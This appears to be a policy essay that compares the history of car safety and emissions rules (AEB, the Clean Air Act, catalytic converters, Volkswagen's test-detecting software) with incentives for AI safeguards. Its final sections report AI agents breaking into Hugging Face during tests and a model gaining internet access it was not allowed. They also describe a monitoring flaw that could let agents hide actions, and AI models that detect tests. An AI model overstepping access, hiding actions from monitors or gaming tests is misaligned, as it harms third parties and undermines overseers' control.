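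Ratings have since given carmakers a reason to protect pedestrians too. To win an IIHS award in 2025, a vehicle needed an acceptable or good rating for avoiding pedestrians, according to ConsumerAffairs' *2025 IIHS Safety Tests and Awards*. As with Euro NCAP's stars, a buyer who only wants an award-winning car also gets one that helps protect people outside it.

Pedestrian AEB arrived before the evidence that it prevents crashes. McQuistion and Flanders cite a 2014 European study by Strandroth and colleagues that found fewer pedestrian collisions among cars with the system. The reduction was not statistically significant, possibly because so few cars had it, so the result is compatible with a large benefit or none.

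### Where the shared equipment falls short

A system can work well for the buyer and still miss the situations in which most pedestrians die, so Shill wants regulators to test AEB in low light. The Regulatory Review's summary says that four out of five collisions with pedestrians happen in low light, but that figure seems to apply to deaths, not collisions. In Tyndall's sample, about half of the collisions happened in daylight. The pedestrian died in 2.8% of those and in 15.6% of the others, so more than 80% of the deaths happened outside daylight hours.

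A system that prevented half of all daytime pedestrian deaths and none at night would look excellent in a daytime test, but it would prevent only about 8% of all pedestrian deaths.

Other vehicles are easier to detect at night than pedestrians because they have lights and reflectors. A system that detects vehicles well enough to satisfy the buyer may still need better sensors to reliably detect a person in dark clothing. If those sensors cost another $100 and the buyer values the improvement at $15, the carmaker has little reason to add them, unless they also do something else the buyer wants, such as help avoid deer. Better headlights are a more promising addition, because drivers want to see where they are going. For its 2025 awards, IIHS required acceptable or good headlights on every version of a winning model.

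Similarly, a driver who finds automatic braking annoying may turn it off. According to PolicyRisk, a system would have to turn itself back on every time the driver started the car to earn NHTSA's proposed check mark for rear automatic braking. It would also have to sound a warning before braking and keep the brakes on until the person behind the car had moved or the driver deliberately overrode it.

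Rear braking is another good candidate for shared equipment. The United States had about 111,000 backing crashes a year from 2017 to 2022, and very few killed a pedestrian. Most buyers will use the system to avoid dents and repair bills, but it can also stop the car for a toddler if carmakers design it to recognize one.

A mandate can require that extra step even where it costs more than buyers will pay, as Europe's automatic emergency braking (AEB) rule does. The industry has challenged the American AEB standard in court. Automatic braking is popular and already in most new vehicles, so the dispute is mainly about how well it has to work.

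## Exhaust limits and the Clean Air Act

Carmakers could add pedestrian detection to a braking system that buyers already wanted. Cleaner exhaust was harder to sell because the person who paid for it got almost none of the benefit. In April 1970, GM was nevertheless promoting a kit that made older cars pollute less.

Fred Bowditch, who directed emission controls at GM, gave a talk at MIT about a kit to reduce exhaust emissions from cars older than the 1968 models, which were the first to have exhaust controls nationwide. The Harvard Crimson published excerpts in *Is it a Kandy-Kolored Streamline Baby Or a Safe, Non-Polluting Motor Vehicle?* The kit cost $9.05 plus labor, and Bowditch said it would cut hydrocarbons by about 50%, carbon monoxide by 35% and nitrogen oxides by 30%. These figures were realistic. *Exhaust Emission Control for Used Cars* (Niepoth, Ransom and Currie, 1971) reported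 cuts of 53%, 33% and 31% from a very similar package on 194 used cars.

Hydrocarbons in exhaust are mostly unburned fuel, and carbon monoxide is a poisonous gas that forms when fuel burns incompletely. Nitrogen oxides form when engine heat makes nitrogen and oxygen from the air combine. In sunlight, hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides react to produce smog. The package that Niepoth and his colleagues tested gave the idling engine more air per unit of fuel, which burned the fuel more completely. It also delayed the spark, which lowered the peak temperature so that less nitrogen oxide formed.

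By GM's figures, a car without controls gave off 567 grams of hydrocarbons a day, about 60% of it through the exhaust. Halving the exhaust emissions would keep about 62 kg per car out of the air each year. But in a city with a million cars, a single kit would reduce the hydrocarbons its buyer breathes by less than a millionth.

Delaying the spark also wastes fuel. California later warned that some devices of this type could reduce gas mileage by as much as 10%. A loss that large would cost a hypothetical owner who spent $300 a year on gas about $30 a year, more than the price of the kit.

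General Motors (1970) advertised the kit mainly as a way for car owners to do their share. The advertisement could give owners a selfish reason for regular maintenance, which also saves them money, but not for the kit. The adoption condition predicts that few owners would buy the kit just to do their share.

### Retrofitting California's used cars

New cars replaced only 7% to 10% of the cars on the road each year, so controls on new cars took a long time to clean the air. California therefore tried to make owners fit controls to used cars.

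Control of car emissions began with the crankcase, the lower part of the engine. Fuel vapor leaks past the pistons into the crankcase and, without a control device, escapes through a vent. The device pipes the vapor back into the engine to burn. A 1963 California law required most used passenger cars to have one by the end of 1965, and the last digit of a car's license plate determined the month.

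Car owners complained that mechanics overcharged them, installed the devices badly and damaged their engines. At a legislative hearing in August 1964, a witness said the state's pollution board had received more than 20,000 complaints about 4 million installed devices (only about one for every 200). But the owners who complained had paid for devices that gave them no noticeable benefit.

In 1965 the legislature passed an emergency law to stop the prosecution of owners who had not complied. Later that year it limited the requirement for 1955 to 1962 models to cars that changed owners in areas with an air pollution district.

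When several states sued the carmakers over pollution controls, the companies reprinted these laws and hearings in General Motors et al.'s *Separate Appendix to Defendants' Supplemental Memorandum* (1971), filed with the Supreme Court. The carmakers had a reason to choose documents that made retrofitting look difficult, but the laws themselves show that California retreated within weeks of the first deadlines.

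A sale is a convenient time to require new equipment, because the new owner has to register the car anyway and is already spending money on it. California used the same approach for exhaust controls. From September 1972, owners of 1955 to 1965 cars in the program had to install an approved device when the car changed hands, and from April 1973 the state extended the approach to nitrogen oxide controls on 1966 to 1970 cars. One approved device for the older cars came from GM, which estimated its installed cost at $25.

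The devices on the older cars cut hydrocarbons by an average of 42%, carbon monoxide by 14% and nitrogen oxides by 10%. Those on the newer cars had to cut nitrogen oxides by about 42% to win state approval, but the average cut was 24%.

Some owners also took the devices off. Curbside Classic's *1967 Buick Electra 225* describes Californians who installed the device once a year to pass the state's emissions test, then removed it. This is an enthusiast's recollection and doesn't show how common the practice was. But one would expect some owners to do this, because the devices reduced fuel economy and performance and gave them no benefit they could notice.

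### The ultimatum and the smog case

Getting crankcase devices onto new cars was much easier. In 1961 Abraham Ribicoff, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW), told carmakers that if they didn't voluntarily install the devices on all 1964 models, he would ask Congress to require them. Four months later the carmakers agreed to do it a year early. According to TIME's *Autos*, GM's device had added only $4.50 to $6.50 to the price of cars sold in California.

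GM later advertised this as a voluntary step taken before any government standard existed, which was true, but it didn't mention the ultimatum. The threat worked partly because compliance cost little and partly because every carmaker agreed, so none was at a disadvantage.

Exhaust controls cost more, and carmakers moved more slowly. The link between cars and smog was already known by then. By 1953 Arie Haagen-Smit, a chemist at the California Institute of Technology, had shown that hydrocarbons react in sunlight to form the substances that irritated people's eyes and damaged crops in Los Angeles. In 1948, motor vehicles there emitted about 850 tons of hydrocarbons a day, out of more than 2,000 tons from all sources.

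In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued GM, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association in what became known as the "smog conspiracy" case, according to the Pop History Dig, a history website. The government alleged that the companies had used their joint pollution research to hold back pollution controls. According to TIME, it also accused them of using a patent-sharing agreement to limit what they would pay outside inventors, and said they had finally acted only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices. The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and Chrysler said the charges would discourage joint work on pollution.

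Carmakers had a motive to avoid competing on exhaust controls. A California law required the controls on new cars once the state had certified at least two workable devices, so a carmaker that perfected one would help trigger a requirement for the whole industry, including itself. Ford could hope to win customers by being first with safety equipment in 1956, but a carmaker that was first with cleaner exhaust could expect mostly extra costs.

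The companies accepted a judgment in October 1969 without a trial. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), which replaced the original terms, records that there had been no testimony, finding or admission. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of the United States* (1981), the original judgment barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission technology or conspiring to present a united front to regulators.

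The settlement doesn't establish whether the companies delayed any device or by how long. Related private suits didn't resolve the question either. The plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* conceded that their case did not concern proof of any specific delay.

A strict ban on cooperation could have done harm too. Companies that share pollution research avoid paying for the same work several times, and none gives up much of a selling point. When Ford testified to the Senate in 1972, it was managing a joint research project with 12 other companies. The 1982 judgment allowed joint research but prohibited agreements to delay installing pollution controls.

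### Limits that carmakers did not know how to meet

*The Incidence of the Costs of Controlling Automotive Air Pollution*, an economist's study, estimates that cars were responsible for about two-thirds of the carbon monoxide that human activity produced in the United States, and about half of the hydrocarbons and nitrogen oxides. It also says that the Clean Air Act of 1970 was the first law in which Congress itself set emission limits for new cars.

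The act required 1975 cars to emit 90% less hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. It also required 1976 cars to emit 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 cars did. Before Congress set these earlier deadlines, the government had planned to reach similar levels by 1980, so that the air would meet health standards by 1990.

This was a technology-forcing standard, a legal limit set beyond what manufacturers can do when it is passed. Before the final vote, GM's president, Edward Cole, wrote to Senator Edmund Muskie, the bill's leading supporter, that GM did not know how to get production cars down to the required levels by 1975. His letter of September 17 is in the Congressional Record's *National Air Quality Standards Act of 1970* (1970). GM could build experimental cars with very low emissions, but Cole compared mass-producing them to building millions of moon rockets instead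 of one at a time.

Cole expected GM to meet the limits that the government had been planning for 1975, which would have cut hydrocarbons by 95% and carbon monoxide by 86% from uncontrolled levels. By his calculation, the bill required cuts of 98% and 97.5%. Under the bill, a car could emit 2% of the original hydrocarbons instead of 5%, and 2.5% of the carbon monoxide instead of 14%, which is 60% and 82% less than the planned limits allowed.

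The regulations expressed the limits in grams per mile. Witnesses at a March 1972 hearing, in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Implementation of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970* (1972), described how far the industry still had to go:

| Pollutant | Limit per mile | Model year | Required cut from uncontrolled cars, by Chrysler's estimate | Cut since 1960 models, by GM's estimate in 1972 |
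|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 g | 1975 | 97% | 85% |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 g | 1975 | 96% | 71% |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 g | 1976 | 93% | 22% |

Nitrogen oxides were clearly the hardest. A car that still emitted 78% of the original amount would have to get down to 7%.

The industry's record gave good reason to doubt its pessimism. At the MIT talk, someone asked Bowditch how GM had responded in 1964, when California proposed exhaust controls for 1966 cars. He said GM had not seen how it could comply in time, but acknowledged that it had succeeded. At federal hearings in 1971, public-interest groups made the same point about earlier deadlines.

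Independent advice was scarce because carmakers knew the most about their own engines. In 1972 Senator Thomas Eagleton complained of "a nice mutual admiration society" in which the industry relied on a National Academy of Sciences report that had relied mainly on the industry's own data.

But Cole's statement that GM did not know how to comply was probably accurate in 1970. A technology-forcing standard depends on engineers finding a solution once they have to look for one. Without such a standard, even a very good exhaust control has few customers. The 1970 act meant that millions of cars a year might soon need catalysts. By March 1972 GM had tried more than 600 catalysts from 42 suppliers, and it expected to spend $225 million on emissions that year, nearly twice as much as in 1970.

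The US Office of Science and Technology warned in February 1972 against "a blind faith in technology," and argued that a rushed effort could delay better solutions. This was a reasonable objection to fixed deadlines, because a company with three years to comply will modify the engine it already builds, even if a different engine would be cleaner in ten years. All the carmakers told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that they had no time to switch engine types.

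### How the catalytic converter solved the problem

The three pollutants are hard to control together because the conditions that reduce one can increase another. A government manual represents gasoline as having 1.85 hydrogen atoms for each carbon atom. Perfect combustion would then be

CH₁.₈₅ + 1.46 O₂ → CO₂ + 0.925 H₂O

Air is mostly nitrogen, so it takes about 14.5 pounds of air to supply exactly enough oxygen to burn one pound of fuel completely. This proportion of air to fuel is called the stoichiometric ratio.

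When an engine gets too little air to burn all its fuel, some of the fuel comes out as carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. With a little more air, the fuel burns more completely, but the heat and spare oxygen produce more nitrogen oxides. With much more air, the flame cools and levels of all three pollutants could in theory be low, but the engines of the time misfired or stalled.

A catalytic converter cleans exhaust after it leaves the engine. It uses a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction without being used up. An oxidation catalyst, which often contains platinum, burns leftover carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons at a lower temperature than a flame needs. It doesn't remove nitrogen oxides, because that requires a reaction that takes oxygen away.

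Ford tried combining nearly every emission control it had in a "kitchen sink" car, including a catalyst, a thermal reactor (a small chamber that burns pollutants at high temperature) and a system that recirculated some of the exhaust through the engine. The car appeared to meet the 1975 limits when it had almost no miles on it. But the act required cars to stay within the limits for 50,000 miles, and every test car exceeded them by a wide margin within the first 15,000.

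The cars also broke down. Six of them had four reactor failures, five catalyst failures and seven problems with exhaust recirculation in their first 25,000 miles. Two engines and two transmissions failed as well.

GM found that its most effective catalysts tended to deteriorate fastest. Excessive heat could ruin a catalyst, and a fouled spark plug could cause that heat by sending unburned fuel into the converter. Material from the fuel also coated the catalyst and kept the exhaust from reaching it. Lead, which refiners added to gasoline to prevent engine knock, was one of the worst contaminants, so converters depended on unleaded fuel being available nationwide.

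GM asked EPA for a one-year suspension in January 1972, and Ford was preparing its own request in March. Donald Jensen, Ford's emissions director, argued that a delay would let the company try converters on part of its production before putting them on every car. He had run California's vehicle pollution board, which certified the first crankcase devices.

His argument had some force, because nobody had mass-produced catalytic converters. An appeals court later sent the dispute back to EPA, which issued its *Decision of the Administrator on Remand* in April 1973. Carmakers got more time, and in 1977 the Senate was still debating limits that would start in 1980.

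Oxidation converters became common on American cars with the 1975 models. The remaining problem was nitrogen oxides, and the solution was the three-way converter. If the engine runs almost exactly at the stoichiometric ratio, the catalyst can take oxygen from the nitrogen oxides and use it to burn the carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons. One of the reactions is

2 NO + 2 CO → N₂ + 2 CO₂

A three-way catalytic converter works only within a narrow range of mixtures of air and fuel, so a sensor measures the oxygen in the exhaust and a controller keeps adjusting the fuel.

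The U.S. Department of Transportation later described the three-way converter as the only device then on production cars that could meet the original 1976 limits. It found that companies outside the car industry, led by catalyst makers, had developed the core technology, although carmakers had also invested heavily in converters. The converter is strong evidence that the limits were achievable, but not by the original deadline. Its origins outside the industry also suggest that the carmakers' view of what was possible was too narrow a basis for setting the limits.

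### What cleaner exhaust cost

In 1971 carmakers gave EPA informal estimates that meeting the 1975 limits would cost $80 to $600 per car. EPA called these estimates preliminary because nobody yet knew what the final system would be.

The higher estimates implied that the act might do more harm than good. Ernest Starkman, the GM vice president who testified in 1972, cited a federal study that put the cost of vehicle emission controls at $95.1 billion over a decade and the benefits at $18.3 billion to $46.3 billion. Most of the cost came from the limit on nitrogen oxides. If these figures were right, the controls would have failed the test of *v* + *e* > *c* even after counting the benefits to everyone who breathed the air.

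Such a study can only price the technology expected at the time. The Congressional Record of a 1977 debate puts the price of Volvo's three-way system at $25 to $50 per car and says the system did better than both the federal and California limits. The speaker was arguing for stricter standards and had picked a favorable example, and one carmaker's price may not have covered all its costs. But the price was far below most of the earlier range, only six years after carmakers had made their estimates.

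Meeting the limits could make cars drive worse. Ford reported that its kitchen sink car could complete the test cycle but drove so poorly that customers would not accept it. The car also had a fuel economy penalty of 27%. Ford had told its engineers to meet the limits first and recover the losses later.

The cars on sale had become worse too. Starkman estimated in 1972 that emission controls had already reduced fuel economy by an average of 20% to 25%, so customers were spending more on fuel. Engineers had lowered compression and retarded spark timing, reversing changes they had once made to get more power and mileage.

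Converters eased this conflict because the engine no longer had to limit emissions on its own. By 1977, a speaker in the Senate put the fuel penalty of existing technology at 11%. Ford expected a penalty of 5% under the proposed limits for 1980, and none by 1981. The Department of Transportation found that three-way systems gave better fuel economy and performance than most other ways of meeting strict limits.

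The burden on drivers depended heavily on timing. People who bought cars in the early 1970s got worse mileage and poorer performance from controls that engineers later replaced with better ones. A slower schedule might have spared some of them, but it would have left more pollution in the air in the meantime and might have weakened the pressure that produced the catalytic converter.

Carmakers could not add the whole cost of emission controls to the sticker price. A study for the California Air Resources Board found that they treated this cost as one factor among many in setting prices, and that the rules had only a minor effect on total sales. It also noted that the industry typically predicts high costs or technical impossibility, but the eventual effects are usually modest. However, regulators usually phase in such rules gradually, so the predictions may fail partly because objections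 have softened the rules.

### Why owners evade exhaust controls

Carmakers must install the equipment a mandate requires, but the owner controls it afterward. In 1972, Senator James Buckley asked Starkman whether ingenious owners would find ways to bypass their catalysts. Starkman replied that GM tried to make its controls hard to tamper with, but had already found "reasonably high levels of tampering," presumably by people who wanted better performance.

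Suppose a control costs its owner *k* a year in fuel and performance. Removing it costs *r*, and the owner has a chance *p* of being caught and paying a fine *F*. In the first year, removal pays if

*k* > *r* + *p* × *F*

The harm to other people doesn't appear in this rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a device wastes $30 of fuel a year and costs $10 to remove. If the chance of being caught is 5%, a fine has to exceed $400 to deter a purely selfish owner. Annual inspections could raise that chance enough for a much smaller fine to work, unless the owner can put the device back for the inspection.

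Drivers who defeated seat-belt interlocks put themselves at greater risk, but removing an exhaust control mainly exposes other people to pollution. Softer hoods also protect other people, but owners give up nothing by keeping them once the car is built, so they have no reason to fit harder ones. Users are most likely to defeat controls that protect other people but place a continuing burden on the user.

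Leaded gasoline created a similar temptation. Where it was cheaper than unleaded, an owner could save money by using it in a car with a catalytic converter. The car would keep running while the lead ruined the catalyst. Many owners of diesel pickups have since removed or reprogrammed their emission controls to get more power or avoid repairs.

Owners may also neglect the equipment. The EPA once estimated that about 80% of roughly 100 million cars on the road did not meet federal emission standards. The causes included tampering, wear, poor adjustment and lack of maintenance. Carmakers had recalled more than 12 million cars to fix emission problems, but many owners never brought them in. Owners may not bother to take a car to the dealer for a repair that mostly benefits other people.

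The best defense against tampering is probably a control that owners have little reason to remove. A three-way converter lowers *k* by letting engineers tune the engine for good mileage, so it deters an owner who only wants to save gas more than a larger fine would.

### When the carmaker games the test

Carmakers face the same temptation on a larger scale. Regulators test a few cars under set conditions, but customers drive millions of cars under many different conditions.

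Some of the gap between prototypes and production cars can be explained without deception. At Bowditch's MIT talk, a questioner cited federal studies which, he said, showed that four out of five GM production cars exceeded the limits their prototypes had met. Bowditch questioned which survey this was, and answered that GM's cars on average met the intent of the standards. A hand-built prototype is likely to be in better condition than a car from the assembly line, so prototype tests will tend to understate the emissions of production cars.

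A defeat device is hardware or software that makes emission controls work in the test but less, or not at all, on the road. Official tests are easy to cheat because manufacturers know the test conditions in advance. Jensen, for example, described the mileage test for 1975 cars as a specific low-speed route that simulated downtown driving.

There can be legitimate reasons for a control to work less in some conditions, which makes the rule harder to write. Several of the nitrogen oxide devices that California approved switched off or restored normal spark timing above 57 mph, and some did the same when the engine got too hot. Their makers did this openly, to prevent overheating. One cheaper device had no such switch, and its maker advised against using it on cars meant for fast driving. A ban on every control that varied with speed or temperature would have ruled out some sensible engineering.

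Volkswagen's cheating had no such excuse. Software in many of its diesel cars detected the official test and fully ran the emission controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen had promoted them as clean diesels, so it evidently thought some customers cared about pollution. But those customers couldn't tell by driving whether the claim was true, and a car with weaker controls may even drive better.

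Researchers exposed the problem by measuring emissions on the road. Tests in unpredictable conditions are harder to cheat on, which matters for any product that can detect a test, including some AI models. A manufacturer can increase pollution from every car of a model without the owners knowing, while an owner who removes a converter affects only one car.

### Health pollutants and greenhouse gases

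Early figures suggested that emission controls were already reducing pollution. Starkman told the Senate that, according to the National Academy of Sciences, atmospheric levels of hydrocarbons from cars had fallen 28% since their 1968 peak, and carbon monoxide levels had fallen 17%. Air monitoring can't show which hydrocarbons came from cars, so the hydrocarbon figure was probably at least partly an estimate based on emissions.

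These declines came before any 1975 car was on the road, so the 1970 act's limits can't have caused them. They reflect the earlier crankcase and exhaust controls, most of which were also responses to government requirements or threats. GM cited the declines as progress that made a delay more acceptable, but they are equally good evidence that requiring controls worked.

They concern pollutants that harm people who breathe them. Carbon dioxide is a separate problem. It warms the climate, and a catalytic converter does nothing to remove it. In fact, the converter turns poisonous carbon monoxide into carbon dioxide:

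2 CO + O₂ → 2 CO₂

A gasoline car's carbon dioxide emissions depend mainly on how much fuel it burns, so a car can meet a strict limit on carbon monoxide and still emit a lot of greenhouse gas. Early exhaust controls that reduced mileage increased carbon dioxide emissions.

Buyers' incentives also differ, because better fuel economy saves them money. A rule on greenhouse gases can therefore require something that buyers partly want. An owner may gain a little power by removing a catalytic converter, but would pay more for gas after making a car less fuel-efficient.

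## What the car history predicts for AI safeguards

As with car features, some AI safeguards protect the person or company that pays for the system, and others protect people who have never used it.

### Sorting AI safeguards by who benefits

Suppose a small firm pays for an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, to clean up the firm's customer records. The firm wants the agent to do the work correctly, keep the records private and leave other files alone. Safeguards against failures in these areas protect the buyer, and a firm that has lost files before will pay a good deal for such safeguards.

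The firm gains almost nothing when the same AI system refuses to help somebody else build a weapon or attack a hospital's network. It also gains little if its agent stays out of a stranger's server, unless the stranger can trace the intrusion back to the firm. These safeguards mainly protect third parties, and several others are mixed:

| Safeguard | Who mainly benefits | Complication |
|---|---|---|
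| Reliable work | Buyer | People who depend on the buyer's work benefit too |
| Keeping the user's data private | Buyer | The data may describe the buyer's customers |
| Not destroying the user's files | Buyer | |
| Refusing to help with weapons or cyberattacks | Third parties | Mistaken refusals cost honest buyers time |
| Keeping agents out of strangers' systems | Third parties | The buyer may get the blame |
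| Staying within the user's permissions | Both | |
| Ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page | Both | A hijacked agent could leak the buyer's data or attack someone else |
| Protecting a model from theft | Developer and third parties | Buyers gain little |

Refusals can make an AI system less useful to a buyer. For example, a security consultant who tests clients' defenses loses time whenever the system misclassifies the work as an attack and refuses to help. Strict refusals therefore resemble speed governors more than softer hoods, because buyers notice them and may look for a product without them.

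Staying within permissions is more like automatic braking. Training that stops an agent from deleting the wrong folder may also help keep it out of a stranger's server, so outsiders get some protection from a feature the buyer wants anyway. But a buyer may be satisfied with an agent that is careful only with the buyer's own files.

### Writers who already compare AI with cars

Arbel (2026), a law professor, argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that American AI needs "its Volvo moment." He thinks rewards are more realistic than mandates while American politicians see AI as a race with China. He proposes tax credits for safety research, modeled on the credit that drew drug companies to rare diseases, along with priority in government purchasing and a presidential medal. Buyers would also get a tax credit, perhaps 10%, for using AI systems with a safety certificate.

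However, Volvo's seat belt protected the people who bought Volvos. The example is a good reason to expect AI companies to compete on reliability, which also benefits their customers. It gives little reason to expect them to compete on refusing to help attackers, since that mainly protects other people.

Arbel's credit for buyers, a Pigouvian subsidy, doesn't depend on the Volvo story, and he wants the certificate to cover properties that markets may not fully price in. If the government pays a credit *g* to anyone who chooses the certified system, a buyer will adopt it when *v* + *g* > *c*, where *v* is what the safeguard is worth to the buyer and *c* is what it costs them. With a 10% credit, a firm that spends $1,000 a month on AI would get $100 back, so it would accept a safeguard that cost it $60 a month even if the safeguard were worth only $5 to the firm.

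The credit would work less well against deliberate misuse, because somebody planning an attack would willingly give up the $100. It also requires certifiers who can tell whether a safeguard works. Arbel concedes that nobody has invented an AI equivalent of the three-point seat belt, and that scores on safety tests tend to rise with a model's general ability. He thinks companies would have little reason to game a modest research credit, but that seems too optimistic, because relabeling existing work costs almost nothing.

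Greg Wilson draws the opposite lesson in Third Bit's *Unsafe at Any Algorithm*. He argues that cars got seat belts and airbags because of laws, and that AI companies now repeat the car industry's arguments. In his account, an industry denies the harm, asks for more study, and then promises that consumers will get safety if they want it. Once a law passes, companies find that compliance costs less than they predicted and start to advertise the new features.

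Parts of that sequence fit exhaust controls and airbags well. But many buyers paid for airbags once they had seen them work, and carmakers then installed them faster than the law required. Wilson therefore goes too far when he writes that every study has falsified the idea that consumers choose safety. His better argument is that consumers can't judge risks they can't observe, though information alone wouldn't persuade them to pay for softer hoods, which protect pedestrians.

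Wilson and Arbel also disagree about seat belts in 1959. Arbel writes that Volvo made the three-point belt standard that year, long before American law required belts. Wilson writes that Sweden required front belts in new cars that year, which would make Volvo a weaker example of voluntary safety, but he gives no source for the date.

Critics of AI regulation also draw lessons from cars. In the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer point out that more than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, after Congress failed to pass two bills that would have helped driverless cars spread. They credit seat belts and backup cameras with reducing harm, but argue that replacing human drivers would do much more. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading AI models.

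Frazier and Thierer acknowledge that the bills would not have prevented all of those deaths. They would probably have prevented only a tiny fraction. To use invented figures, if driverless cars had done 1% of the driving with 80% fewer deaths, they would have saved about 2,200 people over the seven years. That is still a serious harm from delay, and it affects pedestrians as well as passengers.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024) describes early rules that required a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every car. The rules protected bystanders, but they also held cars to walking pace, which removed most of the reason to own one. The institute argues that regulators treated cars like runaway horses, a danger they already understood, and that AI regulators may make the same kind of mistake.

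The flag rule is a good example of a mandate that probably did more harm than good overall. But both arguments are strongest against rules that slow a technology as a whole, and much weaker against a safeguard that costs little and leaves the product as useful as before.

### Why AI companies may protect outsiders too little

Askell and her colleagues, then at OpenAI, expected the usual incentives for safety to be weaker in AI than in older industries. They noted that buyers can't inspect a complex AI system, just as airline passengers can't inspect flight software. Some harms also fall on people who have no say in the purchase. If a court buys biased software to estimate which defendants are dangerous, for example, the defendants suffer. And a company can't pay more than it owns, so it has less reason to worry about a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over.

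Racing makes this worse if being first is valuable. A company that cuts its safety testing can release sooner, which gives its rivals a reason to cut theirs. Drug companies also want to reach the market quickly, but Askell and colleagues argue that they don't all cut testing because regulation, lawsuits and customers already make selling unsafe drugs expensive. They also point out that latecomers sometimes do better than pioneers, since they can copy what worked. If that is true of AI, companies would have less reason to rush.

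Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, put the problem into a model. A single developer sells an AI product to *N* households and charges them everything it is worth to them. Call that total *B*. The product also does harm *h* to each household and to the developer. The developer counts only its own share of the harm, so it keeps selling the product if

*B* > *h*

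But the product is good for society only if

*B* > (*N* + 1) × *h*

In the model with a million households, the developer would keep selling a product that did almost a million times as much harm as good. The developer's own exposure to the harm therefore provides very little protection. This is not a forecast, because real companies also face lawsuits, bad publicity and worried employees.

The result is worse for harms that users misjudge, such as when a product manipulates them or exploits their poor self-control. The developer in the model doesn't suffer these harms, so it never withdraws the product. So even a safeguard that protects buyers can fail to sell if they don't notice the harm it prevents. For example, people are much less likely to notice that a chatbot is manipulating them than that it has deleted a file.

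In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, making developers pay for all the harm would solve the problem, but a company that can't lose more than its revenue will take too much risk at the start. They conclude that the best practical policy combines liability with mandatory tests on a small group of users before a full release.

That conclusion assumes that a small test does almost no harm. In July 2026, however, more than 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed similar incidents from its own tests. A law that requires tests therefore also has to require developers to contain them.

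### Companies will advertise what protects buyers

If the car history is a good guide, AI companies will advertise safeguards for buyers much more than safeguards for strangers. OpenAI's launch of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 fits this prediction. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI said the model follows users' directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets, and that it beat Anthropic's best Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

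OpenAI had withheld the previous version, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly to protect buyers. It said the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done. An agent that stays within its authorization protects both its user and strangers, but an honest report of its work mainly protects the user. A company can present a delay for these reasons as quality control.

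One news story about one launch is weak evidence. A better test would count the claims in many launch announcements, as McQuistion and Flanders did with carmakers' press releases. They found that carmakers mentioned active hoods, usually alongside a good score, so an occasional mention of weapons or cyberattacks would not refute the prediction. The prediction would be wrong if companies promoted protection for strangers as prominently as reliability, and customers paid extra for that protection without benefiting from it.

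Business customers may soon have something to gain from AI safeguards. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), an article by the law firm Baker Botts, advises companies that depend on AI to ask their suppliers about safety testing, security and incident reporting. Two bills in Congress, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let people sue an AI agent's operator as well as its developer over hacking by the agent, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

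Suppose the firm with the customer records faced a one-in-10,000 chance each year of paying $1 million because its agent had broken into someone else's server. A safeguard that removed this risk would be worth $100 a year to the firm. Suppliers would then have a reason to advertise the safeguard, even though it would mainly protect strangers.

### Costly protection for strangers will erode

Competition is likely to weaken a safeguard that is expensive for a company, mostly protects people other than its customers, and isn't required by law. A cheap safeguard can last longer because it barely affects the company's competitive position.

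Anthropic provides the clearest support. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A company far ahead of its rivals can pause and stay ahead, but one in a close race would fall behind, so Anthropic gave up the promise in the situation where keeping it would most hurt its position.

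OpenAI had weakened an earlier commitment too. It promised one of its safety teams 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but according to Arbel the team got only 1% to 2%. Customers would hardly have noticed the shortfall, and OpenAI could use the computing power for products instead.

But in September 2026 OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on October 1, after OpenAI fixed weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions. OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 that month and released its replacement nearly two months later, while competing with Anthropic for business customers.

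These decisions count against the idea that competition always wins, but less so against the narrower prediction. The pause lasted eleven days, about 3% of a year, and OpenAI acted after its agents had already broken into other organizations. Those incidents temporarily made protecting strangers valuable to OpenAI itself, because another one might have cost it more in lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation than the pause did.

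The restrictions on internet access may be a better test. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI barred internet access when it resumed training. If the ban slows its research, OpenAI will have a reason to lift it once public attention fades, especially if its rivals never imposed one.

Outsiders may not see such a change. A buyer can see whether a car has airbags, but even expert reviewers may have to take an AI company's word about its safeguards. METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, reviewed OpenAI's internal system in a pilot earlier in 2026. They found several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified this.

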